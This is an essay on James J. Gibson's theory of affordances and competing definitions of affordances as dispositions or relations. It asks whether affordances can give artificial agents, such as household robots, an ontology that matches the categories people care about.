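# Affordances as a Basis for Human-Relevant Ontology in Artificial Agents

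## What an ontology is, and what Gibson meant by an affordance

An affordance is a possibility for action, good or bad, that an environment offers a creature with given abilities. A rigid, level, knee-high surface affords sitting to an adult, and a cliff edge affords falling. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word, and philosophers, designers and roboticists have since borrowed it for their own purposes. One is to decide which objects and relations an artificial agent, such as a household robot, should represent to deal with the world in terms that matter to people. Whether affordances are adequate for this is an open question.

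A kitchen with a table, four chairs, a kettle and a high shelf can be described in several ways. A physicist could describe it as particles, each with a position and a velocity, including about 10<sup>27</sup> molecules of air and more in the walls and furniture. An object-recognition program would draw a box around each item and label it "chair", "table" or "kettle". Someone who lives there could describe it by what people can do in it, such as sit, boil water, burn a hand, or stand on a chair to reach the shelf. All of these descriptions can be accurate at once, but only the description by actions changes with who is in the room. For a toddler, the shelf is out of reach, the chair is something to climb, and pulling the kettle's dangling cord could bring down boiling water. Actions also group objects differently than labels do. The things people can sit on include the windowsill but not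 a chair with a cracked leg.

Gibson drew much the same dividing line in *The Meaningful Environment*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. He wrote that ecological reality, unlike physical reality, consists of meaningful things. People would have to impose meaning on the entities of physics if they perceived them, but they can discover meaning if they perceive surfaces, openings and edges at their own scale. His claim is about people and other animals, so extending it to machines requires some care about what it means for a machine to have a thing in its ontology.

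### Three uses of the word "ontology"

Philosophers who study ontology ask what exists. For example, they ask whether there are chairs or only particles in the shape of chairs, and whether there are holes or debts. The answer, if there is one, doesn't depend on what people find useful to write down.

Computer scientists use the word in a more modest sense. In a knowledge base, an ontology is a formal vocabulary made up of classes such as Chair and Furniture, relations such as "is a kind of" and "is on top of", and rules for combining them. A program can use it to infer that whatever is true of all furniture is true of chairs. The person who writes the ontology can leave out holes without denying that they exist.

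A neural network trained on millions of images treats some inputs alike and others differently. Its ontology, in this sense, consists of the kinds and relations it distinguishes in this way. No one writes this ontology, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or internal activity, and what they find may not correspond to any word. A single robot can easily have a written vocabulary that doesn't match its learned one. For example, its database may have an entry for Chair, while the vision network that feeds the database has learned to respond to four thin legs and a back.

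Gibson was making a claim about ontology in the philosopher's sense, that affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them. If he was right, the engineer's vocabulary and the network's concepts can each describe affordances correctly or incorrectly. Otherwise, a vocabulary of affordances might still be useful, but the people who wrote it would have chosen its categories rather than discovered them.

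An agent's concepts should match people's because people depend on that match when they give it instructions and interpret its reports. Suppose a woman tells the kitchen robot to leave a place for her father to sit. The label "chair" is no help if the only free chair is cracked, so the robot has to sort things by whether they would hold him at a height he can get up from. She will also assume, without saying so, that the robot won't put the hot kettle next to him or clear the seat by sweeping her laptop off it. Nobody can list such assumptions in advance, so people rely on the listener to sort the situation into roughly the same categories as they do. If the robot then reports that the seat is ready, the report is of little use unless she and the robot count the same things as seats.

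An agent's ontology needn't match a person's at every level. A robot can store a seat as a cloud of depth measurements, provided it draws the distinctions that matter to people. A trained model might not draw them by default, since some of its concepts may have no human counterpart.

### Information in the light

Ecological psychology, the school James and Eleanor Gibson founded, studies perception as the pickup of information for action. It grew out of a disagreement with the premise that the eye receives a flat image, which infinitely many solid scenes could have produced, so the perceiver must use prior knowledge to infer which scene is really there. Warren complains in *Information Is Where You Find It* (2021) that most textbooks on vision still open with this premise. He objects that it leaves unexplained how the perceiver could have acquired that knowledge before being able to see.

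During the Second World War, Gibson led a US Army Air Force group that studied how pilots judge space when they fly and land. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* (Sedgwick, 2021) traces his later theory back to that work. The traditional question was how an eye could measure the distance to a point in empty space, which it can't do because every point along a line of sight falls on the same spot of the retina. But a pilot has terrain below. Points on the terrain at different distances fall on different spots, and the texture of the ground gets finer toward the horizon. The retinal image therefore carries information about distance for a creature that lives on or above a surface.

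Gibson later shifted his attention from the retina to the light. Light in a room bounces between surfaces until it reaches every point from all directions, and it has structure because different surfaces, such as the table and the floor, reflect it differently. The ambient optic array is that structure around a point of observation, whether or not an eye is there. The chapter summary *The Ambient Optic Array (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 5)* (2026) describes it as a nest of solid angles that share an apex at that point, such as a large one for the table top with smaller ones inside it for the grain of the wood. When the observer walks, the array flows. The changes in its structure are specific to the walking, while the features that persist, such as the relations among the corner angles of a rectangular table, are specific to the table.

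Ecological information is structure in light, sound or touch that depends on its source in a regular way and can therefore inform about it. Warren requires this dependence to follow from physical law under the conditions in which a species lives, whereas a cue is often right but not always. He recalls a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a small neural network to catch a ball and varied the correlation between the network's input and the ball's landing point. The number of training rounds the network needed began to fall above a correlation of 0.90 and fell sharply above 0.95.

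The height of a kitchen chair makes a good concrete case. Suppose the observer's eyes are 160 cm above the floor, the seat is 45 cm high, and the chair stands 3 m away. The line of sight to the horizon runs parallel to the floor, so the horizon marks a height of 160 cm on everything that stands on the floor, near or far. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the chair's front leg, and β the angle from the horizon down to the front edge of the seat, directly above that foot. With eye height *E*, seat height *H* and distance *d*, tan α = *E*/*d* and tan β = (*E* − *H*)/*d*. Subtract one from the other, divide by tan α, and the distance cancels:

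$$\frac{H}{E}=\frac{\tan\alpha-\tan\beta}{\tan\alpha}$$

(Sedgwick and Warren both give this "horizon ratio" with a plus sign, for objects that rise above the horizon.) The two angles are about 28 and 21 degrees at 3 m, and about 15 and 11 degrees at 6 m, but the horizon ratio is 0.28 at both distances. So the light at the observer's eye fixes the seat's height as a fraction of the observer's eye height, and the observer doesn't need to work out how far away the chair is. For a child whose eyes are 100 cm up, the same chair gives 0.45.

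This works only if the chair stands on the same surface as the observer and the observer can locate the horizon. Walls hide the horizon indoors, but Sedgwick points out that the lines of the floor and ceiling converge on it, and that people can judge eye level moderately well even in the dark. From an upstairs window, or in a photograph taken from an unknown height, an observer can still compare objects with one another but cannot scale them to a body, which is a handicap for any machine that learns about chairs from photographs.

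### Gibson's definition

In *The Theory of Affordances*, another chapter of the 1979 book, Gibson defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. He explained that he had made up the noun because no existing term referred to the environment and the animal together in the way he wanted.

In Gibson's leading example, the ground affords support if its surface is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A surface that is also knee-high affords sitting, whatever its colour and whether it is a ledge or a couch. A physicist could measure each of these properties in standard units, but would have to compare the measurements with a particular body to determine whether the surface is a seat. A surface that is knee-high for a child is too low to be knee-high for an adult, and the surface of a pond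 supports a water bug but not a person.

Gibson concluded that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, or else it is both. His successors still disagree over whether affordances are dispositions of things or relations between things and animals, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Other parts of his definition are clearer. Affordances can be harmful as well as useful. A knife affords cutting and, if held the wrong way, being cut. One thing can also have many affordances at the same time. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and Gibson thought this freed psychology from the idea that objects come in fixed classes with defining features. People can see what a thing is good for without classifying it. An affordance also exists whether or not anyone perceives it. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, give the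 example of a hidden door in a panelled room, which affords passage to anyone of the right size although nothing visible reveals it.

The more radical proposal is that people perceive affordances directly, without inference. Gibson reasoned that light contains information about the layout and composition of surfaces, and that these, taken relative to an animal, may be all there is to what the surfaces afford. He concluded that an animal that perceives the layout and composition therefore perceives the affordances. The horizon ratio shows how this could work for a seat, since it gives the seat's height relative to the observer's eye height. According to Warren, an animal can perceive an affordance if there is information that specifies the relevant relation between environment and animal, and he leaves it to experiment to find out which affordances meet this condition. Gibson granted that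 people mistake poison ivy for ivy, and acid for water.

### Demand characters and perceived affordances

Gibson had predecessors among the Gestalt psychologists. He was in contact with them from 1928 to 1941, according to a biographical account from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). One of them, Kurt Koffka, had observed that things seem to tell people what to do with them: a handle "wants to be grasped", a postbox invites a letter. Koffka called this a thing's demand character. Kurt Lewin had a similar concept, which his translators rendered as "invitation character" or "valence". Both men located this character in the perceiver's experience and tied it to the perceiver's needs, so a postbox has a demand character only for someone with a letter to post.

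Gibson kept the observation but held that an affordance does not depend on need. The real postbox, he wrote, lets people who write letters mail them, provided their community has a postal system, and it still affords this when nobody has a letter to mail. The pull that people feel when they do have a letter is separate and temporary. Later ecological psychologists use the term "invitation" for an affordance that draws a particular person to act at a particular moment.

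The difference matters in practice for an agent that looks after a building. A fire door has no demand character on an ordinary afternoon, so an agent that represented only what people currently want from things would have no reason to avoid stacking boxes against it.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced the word "affordance" to design in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) and changed its meaning. McGrenere and Ho quote his definition, which refers to the "perceived and actual properties" of a thing, and an endnote in which he attributes affordances to mental interpretation based on past experience. They illustrate the difference from Gibson's definition with a door that has neither a handle nor a flat panel. By Gibson's definition, the door affords opening to anyone able to push or pull it, whereas on Norman's original usage it does so only if there is a visible clue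 that the person has learned to interpret.

In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) took the blame for the confusion. He said he had really been talking about perceived affordances, which are "not at all the same as real ones". By then he was exasperated with designers who thought that drawing an icon on a screen added an affordance. The user can already click on any pixel, and the icon is a convention about where clicking will do something useful.

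An ontology for agents first needs Gibson's sense of affordance. Gibson gives the example of a person who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. An agent that recorded only perceived affordances would list the doorway as clear. But the agent should also represent what the person perceives, so that it can warn them in time.

### Four requirements

A basis for human-relevant ontology has at least four things to do, and Gibson's definition does not guarantee any of them.

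An ontology has to select some things over others. A kitchen offers more possible actions than anyone could list. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a reader's device affords throwing across the room, and that their chair affords crawling under. An agent that listed every possible action instead of every particle would be no closer to knowing what matters in the kitchen.

An ontology also has to specify where one thing ends and another begins. Gibson defined a detached object as one that somebody can move without breaking the continuity of any surface. By that test, a cup is a separate object but the corner of a table is not. But he allowed that places need not have sharp boundaries, and it is hard to count the places to sit along a garden wall.

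A machine must be able to detect whatever the basis picks out. A robot with a camera at a known height could already apply the horizon ratio to a seat, but no camera will find the hidden door from its appearance. Most cases lie between these two, and a robot may lack the information that a person gets from the hands or the sense of balance.

Finally, the basis has to cover what people care about. Gibson was confident that affordances do, and held that what other persons afford comprises "the whole realm of social significance for human beings". This is an ambitious claim for a concept whose best-understood example is a knee-high surface that people can sit on. A kitchen table may have belonged to somebody's grandmother, and one of the chairs may be reserved for one member of the family. These facts affect how the family would want a robot to treat the furniture, even though they don't change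 how much weight it can hold.

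## Gibson's inventory of the human-scale environment

Much of chapter 3 of Gibson's 1979 book lists the kinds of things that people and other animals live among. Gibson called the list a first attempt, and thought that architects, designers and social scientists needed such a vocabulary in place of geometry's points, lines and planes. Mace's *James J. Gibson's Ecological Approach* describes this part of the theory as an ontology, an account of what there is to perceive. Gibson needed this account before he could say what information light carries about those things and how animals pick it up.

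Gibson defines some entries in his inventory by how surfaces are arranged and others by what an animal can do there. An ontology based on the inventory should distinguish these two kinds of entry.

### Surfaces and what they enclose

Gibson divides the environment into a medium (air, for people), substances such as wood and soil, and the surfaces where medium and substance meet. The ground is the surface of the earth, which is level on average and serves as the reference for every other surface. An enclosure is a layout of surfaces that surrounds some of the medium, as the walls, floor and ceiling of a kitchen do. A detached object, such as a loose stone, a spoon or a cat, is a layout of outward-facing surfaces surrounded by the medium. An attached object, such as a house on its foundations, is continuous with something else, usually the ground. A hollow object, such as a pot or a snail shell,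 is an object from the outside and an enclosure from the inside.

The closest geometrical counterpart of a surface is a plane, but a plane has no colour or texture and nobody can see it. A plane also has two sides, whereas a surface has only one, because there is a substance such as wood or rock behind it. Two planes meet in a line, but two flat surfaces meet in either an edge, which encloses a substance, or a corner, which encloses air. Gibson points out that you can bark your shin only on an edge. Abstract geometry can't distinguish an object from an enclosure, because the same six rectangles describe a solid box and an empty room. It also has no up or down. Geometers locate a point by its coordinates, but people locate a place by the larger place it belongs to, as in "the top shelf of the cupboard by the kitchen door".

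Gibson adds that one can count objects but not substances or the ground, so a cook can have six eggs but not six flours. It is not always clear what counts as a separate object, though. Gibson treats a tree as an attached object for the animals around it, but as a detached one when considered as a whole plant with its roots between particles of soil. *The Meaningful Environment (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 3)* (2026), a commentary on the chapter, describes these categories as fluid and relative to the animal and environment under discussion. A cupboard door is also hard to classify. It swings without breaking any surface, which is Gibson's test for a detached object, but someone would have to unscrew it to carry it away.

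In *Do Mountains Exist?*, Smith and Mark (2003) use the detached object as a standard for judging other things. The boundary between a cat and the carpet isn't arbitrary. A mountain may have a crisp boundary with the air above it, but it usually has none at its foot, and only human habits of perception and action separate mountains from hills and ridges. Those habits may vary, so a German *Berg* needn't coincide with an English mountain. Smith and Mark still conclude that mountains exist. They place mountains where the behaviour of organisms meets the large-scale environment, and compare them in this respect to affordances.

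### Paths, brinks and tools

Gibson defines most of the rest of the inventory by action. A path affords walking from one place to another, so it must be fairly free of rigid, foot-sized obstacles. A barrier stops an animal from going through and usually from seeing through, although a sheet of glass blocks only movement and a cloud blocks only sight. A brink is a place to fall off. A step is also a drop, but it is small relative to the animal, so a drop of 40 cm is a step for most adults and a brink for a baby who has just begun to crawl.

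These entries show what Gibson means when he calls ecological reality, unlike physical reality, meaningful. The meaning of a brink is what will happen to an animal that goes over it. Gibson describes a gradient of danger that rises toward the edge, and a similar one around a fire, which warms at one distance and burns at another. In his view, the danger exists relative to the animal's size and build, and the animal can perceive it without first perceiving a neutral drop.

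This sense of "meaning" is narrower than what people usually mean when they call a present meaningful. It fits fires and cliffs well but a family photograph less well. Gibson puts pictures and writing in a separate class called displays, which are surfaces that people have treated so that they carry information about more than the surfaces themselves.

*The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), from the same series of commentaries, explains that Gibson's contrast with "physical" reality is only a contrast between his approach and that of physics, though the wording can suggest that there are two realities. Mace makes the related point that a sheet of brass is just as real as an atom of copper, even though the two belong to different levels of description.

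Tools are detached objects that people can grasp, carry and manipulate, and they are usually rigid. Gibson says that a tool in use is a sort of extension of the hand and no longer part of the user's environment. He also excludes clothes from the wearer's environment while they are being worn, and infers that the boundary between animal and environment can shift. This seems right as an observation about action, because a loaf affords slicing to a person holding a bread knife but only tearing to the same person without one. However, it is awkward for an inventory of the environment, because the knife is removed when someone picks it up and added again when they put it down. A household robot would need to keep track of the knife throughout, especially while someone is moving it.

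Other animals, including people, are detached objects that move by themselves, each with its own style of movement. Their affordances depend on temporary states as well as permanent features, so a dog may afford play when it is awake and a bite when somebody startles it. Animals also respond to each other, and Gibson describes social interaction as a loop in which each party's behaviour affords behaviour to the other, as a buyer's does to a seller. He admits that his few paragraphs on the subject are far from adequate.

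### A niche as a set of affordances

Ecologists distinguish an animal's habitat, where it lives, from its niche, which is closer to how it lives. A robin and an earthworm can share a lawn but occupy different niches. Gibson suggests that "a niche is a set of affordances". The environment offered ways of getting food and shelter before there were animals to use them, and some niches may still be empty.

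This idea is attractive for an ontology because an agent that is to deal with people could start from the human niche and ignore whatever lies outside it. *Toward a Realistic Science of Environments* (Smith, 2009) develops the idea. Molecules make up cells, cells make up leaves, and leaves make up trees and forests, and each kind of organism is tuned to objects at particular levels. The molecules in a bathroom mirror, for example, are normally not part of the environment of a person washing in front of it.

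Stuart Katz argued in 1987 that Gibson's theory, which gives each species its own niche, also puts each species in its own world. Water is a substance to people and a medium to fish, so on his reading nobody could say what water is without saying for whom. Smith answers that species divide up a single world in different ways, just as one can slice a cheese into triangles or discs, though not both at once, and it remains the same cheese. This answer preserves Gibson's realism, and Gibson himself insisted that there is only one world. It also makes a fish's way of dividing up the world as true as a person's, so an agent should choose the human way because it has to work with people, not because that way is the true one.

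Gibson also denies that each observer lives in a private environment. No two people can stand in the same spot at once, but each can walk to where the other stood and see the same surfaces from there. The commentary on chapter 3 applies this idea to teamwork in sports. Some sports researchers explain teamwork by mental models that each player has to build privately, and that may not match. If the environment is shared, team-mates can instead coordinate by perceiving the same field of affordances.

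The niche doesn't fully determine which affordances to select, though. Gibson mentions that people sit in some cultures where people in others kneel or squat, so "the human niche" may cover several ways of life. A set also needs members that one can tell apart, and Gibson gives no rule for deciding whether six identical chairs contribute six affordances to the niche or one.

### The classification problem

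In a boxed note entitled "To Perceive An Affordance Is Not To Classify An Object", Gibson gives the example of a stone that can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. He adds that people who know what they can do with the stone may call it whatever they like, and cites Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that things with the same name may share only a family resemblance rather than a defining feature.

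The claim in the title is plausible as psychology, since a toddler can climb onto a chair without knowing that it's a chair. But if seeing what a thing affords isn't classifying it, a theory of how people see affordances doesn't explain how they classify things. Gibson was aware of this gap. Mace recalls that after a seminar with philosophers at Binghamton, Gibson wondered aloud how his theory dealt with concepts such as the integral in calculus. Mace doesn't know of any answer that Gibson later gave.

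An agent that works with people has to get from affordances to kinds of object, because people give instructions in nouns. The table lists what five household things afford one ordinary adult, to show what happens when someone tries to do this.

| | Sit on it | Prop a light door open | Knock in a tack | Carry water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | yes | yes | no | no |
| Steel bucket | yes, upside down | yes, filled | no | yes |
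| Fist-sized stone | no | yes | yes | no |
| Heavy saucepan | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Low windowsill | yes | no | no | no |

(Some of the entries are judgement calls. A determined person could drive in the tack with a chair leg.)

The mapping between objects and uses is many-to-many. The stone has two uses, and several objects can serve each use. Groups of objects that share a use also overlap, since the bucket belongs with the chair for sitting and with the saucepan for carrying water.

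Suppose two things are the same kind if their rows match. All four columns together give five kinds. Removing the last column leaves three, because the chair then matches the bucket and the stone matches the saucepan. Adding columns can split kinds further. With *n* yes-or-no columns, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible rows, which is 16 for four actions and more than a million for twenty. Two chairs that differ in height by three centimetres would count as different kinds if one column were "get up from it with a bad knee". The number of kinds therefore depends on which actions somebody chose to list, and the idea of an affordance does not determine which ones to list.

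The rows are a deeper problem, because somebody had to divide the house into objects such as a chair and a bucket before filling in any cells. An adult can't sit comfortably on one brick but can sit on a stack of twenty, so there is as much reason to give the stack a row as the chair. The same is true of the saucepan's handle, which affords grasping when the rest of the pan is too hot to touch.

Gibson's concept of a detached object would help in listing objects, and its definition refers to use only in requiring that somebody could move the object. Smith (2001), in *Objects and Their Environments*, develops a stricter criterion from Aristotle. A substance, or individual thing, has a complete boundary of its own, can exist independently, and has no part that is itself a substance. An attached arm isn't a substance, although it would become one if it came off. By this criterion, a saucepan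 would be listed, but its handle and a stack of bricks would not. The resulting list is definite but leaves out things that people use all the time, including handles and doorways, so an agent would need a second list for those.

People's everyday categories follow action to some extent. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found that the basic categories of concrete objects are the most inclusive ones whose members share many attributes, call for similar movements and have similar shapes. "Chair" is a basic category and "furniture" isn't, since people use a lamp and a bed quite differently. People can sit on an upturned bucket as they would on a chair, but it lacks a chair's shape. For manufactured things, Smith and Mark add the function that the designer had in mind. A bucket affords both sitting and carrying water, but it is a bucket because somebody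 made it for carrying. A person who can see everything the bucket affords may still not know this history.

### Two routes from affordances to concepts

Ecological empiricism, a recent position in the philosophy of mind and metaphysics, holds that natural properties are the ones people discover by interacting with things. It starts from the puzzle of why "green" seems to pick out something in nature when "grue" doesn't. Nelson Goodman invented the property "grue", which in one version belongs to a thing that is green at one time and blue at a later one. The ecological empiricist answers that nothing anyone does with an emerald correlates with its being grue.

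On this account, the process begins before birth. A baby moves its limbs without intending to and registers the movement and the sensations that regularly follow, such as pressure on the skin. From this it learns that things are touchable or soft. It then learns which visible features go with these qualities, so that a teddy bear comes to look soft. Finally, the child learns to disregard its own movements and treats what is left as a feature of the object. "Bump-into-able" becomes the concept of being solid, and "sit-on-able" becomes the concept of a seat. In this last step, the brain might predict the sensations its own movements will cause, discount them, and attribute the rest to the object, but so far this is only a sketch.

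This explains how someone could acquire the column headings but not the rows, because it assumes that the child can already represent separate objects for the concepts to apply to. It also has difficulty with relevance. An ecological empiricist grades how natural properties are by how reliable the correlations behind them are. Being an instrument for piercing is therefore more natural than being a fork, since piercing depends on physics and being a fork depends partly on custom. For a metaphysician, the most natural properties are those that scientists can measure best. The position also allows a second ranking, for psychologists, which favours properties that people discover through simple movements, such as hardness. Forks do badly in both rankings, although a robot that lays the table needs to know about them.

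In *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts*, Heras-Escribano, Travieso and Lobo (2024) keep the idea of direct perception, which ecological empiricists give up. They argue against nativists such as Jerry Fodor, who compare concepts to words in a language of thought, and empiricists such as Jesse Prinz, who regard them as copies of perceptual states. Both camps treat concepts as mental representations. Against Prinz, Heras-Escribano et al. cite experiments in which a device translates visual patterns into vibrations on the skin. Participants could distinguish some of these patterns as efficiently by touch as by sight, which suggests that the information isn't tied to one sense.

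Heras-Escribano and colleagues base their own account on what people come to expect. Someone who turns a doorknob for the first time learns what follows, and after many doors they expect a limited range of outcomes. They also become disposed to move and stand in certain ways, and these dispositions settle into what the philosopher John Dewey called a habit. The habit is flexible enough to revise, as it would have to be if a door one day tipped over like a drawbridge. The researchers call the resulting repertoire of expected consequences an embodied concept. It generalises from particular cases, as ordinary concepts do, but it needs no words, so infants and some animals can have embodied concepts too.

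The doorknob is a harder case for them than they acknowledge. They say that there is no ecological information about which way the door will rotate, yet people expect it to swing about a vertical axis. They also say that such expectations rest on the same ecological principles as getting out of the way of an approaching object. But the structure of the light can specify the object's approach, while the expectation about the door depends on the person's history with doors. A critic could reasonably say that whatever preserves that history is a representation.

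Embodied concepts leave the classification problem unsolved. They distinguish actions more finely, because a habit connects an action with its outcome. Turning a doorknob and turning a tap involve similar wrist movements, for example, but people expect different results. Sitting on an upturned bucket and sitting on a stool have much the same outcome, however, so a person could easily form the same habit for both. Heras-Escribano and colleagues don't claim to offer a complete theory, and they leave the formation of ordinary concepts to the stage at which "language enters the scene". By then, the people who teach a child to speak already have separate words for buckets and stools, so even a child who had only ever sat on buckets would learn to call them buckets.

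## Affordances as dispositions and as relations

Gibson's successors have tried to define more exactly what an affordance is, but they haven't agreed. Suppose a healthy woman whose legs are 80 cm long is standing at the bottom of a staircase with risers 20 cm high. All sides would agree that the staircase affords climbing to her. They disagree about whether the affordance belongs to the staircase or to the woman and the staircase together, and so about when it begins and ends.

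In *Perceiving Potentiality*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter lists four points that she thinks everyone who accepts affordances agrees on. First, an affordance entails a real possibility, so the woman can climb the stairs as things stand, not just in the sense that climbing them is logically possible. Second, an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it. Third, it is relative to animals, since the same stairs don't afford climbing to a newborn. Fourth, animals can perceive it, at least in typical cases. Whether they perceive it directly is a separate dispute, and Vetter assumes that they do. The definitions below all try to respect these four points.

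### A disposition and its complement

A disposition is a property that a thing can have without displaying it. Salt is soluble even when dry. In 1981 the psychologist Michael Turvey and three colleagues proposed that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment. Dispositions come at least in pairs, as salt's solubility is paired with water's ability to dissolve it. An affordance is paired with an effectivity, which is an animal's matching ability. For example, a crevice affords crawling into, and a lizard that is narrow enough has the effectivity to do so.

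Turvey gave this idea formal conditions in 1992. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, set them beside later definitions to find out what a roboticist could use. Let *X* be the staircase and *p* one of its properties, and let *Z* be the woman and *q* one of hers. Bringing the two together gives a system

$$W_{pq}=j(X_p,Z_q)$$

where *j* stands for juxtaposition. Then *p* is an affordance of *X*, and *q* is the matching effectivity of *Z*, if and only if there is a third property *r* such that

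- *W* has *r*,
- *W* has neither *p* nor *q*, and
- neither *X* nor *Z* has *r*.

In the staircase example, *r* is climbing. No climbing occurs in an empty stairwell or when the woman is standing in a field. It occurs in the system of woman and stairs once she starts up, but that system is neither climbable nor able to climb.

These conditions alone are too broad. Suppose the staircase weighs 300 kg and the woman 70 kg. Together they weigh 370 kg, not 300 kg or 70 kg, and neither weighs 370 kg alone. By the formula, the staircase's weight is then an affordance and the woman's weight an effectivity. Turvey's definition in words rules this out because it requires an affordance to be a disposition whose complement is a disposition of an organism, and the two weights don't complement each other in that way. Ruling out such cases therefore depends on the notion of a complement, which the formula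 doesn't define.

Turvey and his colleagues also distinguished what makes an affordance possible from what lets an animal detect it. Their example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems. A biologist can explain the climbing by the rigidity of the stem, the mass of the snail and the viscosity of its mucus. The snail doesn't have to detect any of these, only a visible property that is linked by natural law to climbable stems in its habitat, perhaps an upright opaque surface that is tall enough and neither too wide nor too narrow in its field of view. Similarly, an engineer who wants a robot to recognise climbable stairs needs to identify both what makes stairs climbable, such as the strength of the timber, and what the robot can detect that indicates they are climbable.

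### Properties of the pair

Thomas Stoffregen objected in 2003 to treating affordances as properties of the environment alone. If they were, a woman who perceived that a staircase was climbable would learn about the staircase but not about herself. She would perceive that creatures with legs of a certain length can climb it, but would still have to infer that she is such a creature. Gibson wanted to explain perception without such inferences.

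Stoffregen therefore made an affordance a property of the whole animal-environment system. He kept Turvey's *X*, *Z*, *p* and *q*, and used the relation between *p* and *q*, which he wrote *p*/*q*, to define a higher-order property *h*. Then *h* is an affordance of the system if and only if the system has *h* and neither *X* nor *Z* has it. If *p* is the height of a riser and *q* the length of the woman's leg, *h* could be the body-scaled ratio 20/80, or 0.25. The woman and the stairs have this ratio before she takes a step, whereas *r* in Turvey's version is the climbing itself. But Stoffregen's definition does not include action, so it too lets in things that nobody would call affordances, such as the ratio of riser height to the length of the woman's hair.

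Anthony Chemero's definition, also from 2003, includes the action. He held that affordances are relations between the abilities of organisms and features of the environment, and wrote them as

$$\text{Affords-}\varphi\,(\text{feature},\ \text{ability})$$

where φ is the behaviour. On the staircase, φ is climbing, the feature is the flight of 20 cm steps, and the ability is the woman's ability to step up. As Şahin and colleagues explain, an ability in this sense is more than a bodily measurement. It is a capacity that the species evolved or the individual developed. Two women with 80 cm legs may differ a good deal in what they can climb, if one of them has arthritis.

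Chemero also uses the word "feature" in a special sense. Someone who notices that a car is dented attributes a property to the car, but someone who notices that it is raining doesn't attribute rain to anything, since "it" doesn't stand for an object. Chemero thinks that perceiving an affordance is more like noticing rain, in that the woman perceives something about the whole situation, including herself.

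He had a further argument for relations. If two people directly perceive the same climbability, nothing seems to distinguish her perception from his, whereas if each perceives a relation to their own abilities, the two perceptions differ. Vetter replies that this doesn't favour relations over properties, because "climbable by her" and "climbable by him" are already different properties of the staircase. The psychologist Andrew Wilson, who defends Turvey's view, instead attributes the difference to the information. The two people stand in different places and receive different light from the same staircase, so their perceptions can differ even if they perceive the same thing. Wilson's reply seems better, because people who carry a sofa upstairs together need to perceive the same stairs as climbable, and this is harder to explain if each perceives a private relation.

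### Whether a disposition must show itself

Turvey assumed that dispositions "never fail to be actualized when conjoined with suitable circumstances". This is plausible for salt in water. But if the staircase's climbability is such a disposition, the woman would seemingly have to climb the stairs whenever she reached the bottom step. Stoffregen objected that affordances are "what one can do, not what one must do".

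Andrea Scarantino's definition, again from 2003, is a dispositional one that avoids this result by spelling out the circumstances. Roughly, *X* affords *M* to the organism *O* at a given time if the following holds:

$$C \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(T \;\Rightarrow\; M(X,O)\ \text{with probability } p\bigr)$$

Each arrow means "if this were the case, that would be the case". *C* stands for normal background conditions, such as dry treads and enough light. *T* is a triggering circumstance, and *M* is what then happens, here the woman's climbing the stairs. (*p* is now a probability rather than a property of the staircase.) If *T* is her trying to climb, the stairs don't compel her to do anything. The analysis also covers things that happen to an organism. For the affordance of falling downstairs, *T* could be a slip.

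Chemero raised a different problem with treating abilities as dispositions, which is that abilities can fail. A person who is able to climb stairs may still trip on them, even when nothing is wrong with the stairs, whereas soluble salt always dissolves in water under the right conditions. He concluded that abilities are more like biological functions, which an organ has because of its history and keeps when it malfunctions, as a heart does when it misses a beat.

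Wilson answers that the conditions for something as complicated as climbing are often unmet, even when they seem to be met. While the woman is sitting at breakfast, she isn't a device for climbing stairs. To become one, she has to stand up, balance and coordinate her legs, and she may not manage it. An organism complements only a few of the affordances around it at a time, so the others don't manifest.

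This answer preserves the rule that dispositions always manifest in the right conditions, but the rule becomes empty if every stumble counts as proof that a condition was missing. The answer also makes effectivities very short-lived, since the woman loses hers whenever she sits down. People sometimes mean ability in this momentary sense. A robot about to hand her a basket of laundry on the landing needs to know what she can do in the next few seconds. But someone planning an escape route needs to know whether she could climb the stairs if an alarm woke her, and she may have that ability even while asleep. Chemero and Wilson may each be right about one of these kinds of ability.

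Vetter characterises a disposition by what can happen, without a conditional about what would happen. The suffix "-able" expresses possibility. Some dispositions, such as talkativeness, have no obvious trigger, and dispositions come in degrees, whereas a conditional is either true or false. A champagne glass breaks more easily than a rock, but both can break. Vetter calls the property they share to different degrees a potentiality, and argues that affordances are potentialities. A potentiality still belongs to a particular thing. A glass packed in bubble wrap is as fragile as before, even though it can't easily break.

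She objects that conditional definitions are too strict. An object of the right size affords grasping to an infant, but the infant misses most of the time, so it isn't true that the infant would grasp it if it tried. Similarly, suppose a toddler gets onto the first step of the staircase in one attempt out of ten. Scarantino could describe this by setting the probability to 0.1, but Vetter notes that he is inclined to reserve the term for reliable cases. That would be a bad restriction for anyone minding the toddler, since one success in ten is reason enough for a stair gate. An agent would do better to keep the probability and choose a threshold to suit the purpose. Someone carrying a piano up the stairs would want a probability much closer to 1.

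### Before there is anyone to climb

Edward Reed argued that affordances help drive natural selection, and that some of them must therefore exist before the animals that use them. If a berry was edible before any animal could digest it, that might help explain why some animals evolved the ability to digest it. Relational definitions have trouble with this, because where there are no abilities, the features of the environment have nothing to be related to. Gibson's remark that some niches may be empty raises the same difficulty.

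Turvey's definition does no better, since he and his colleagues held that dispositions exist in a lifeless world but affordances exist only together with living things. Chemero compared affordances to loveliness, an example he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A valley can be lovely while nobody is looking at it. The comparison explains how a staircase in an empty house can still afford climbing, but it is less clear whether it explains how a rocky slope could do so in a world where no animal has legs.

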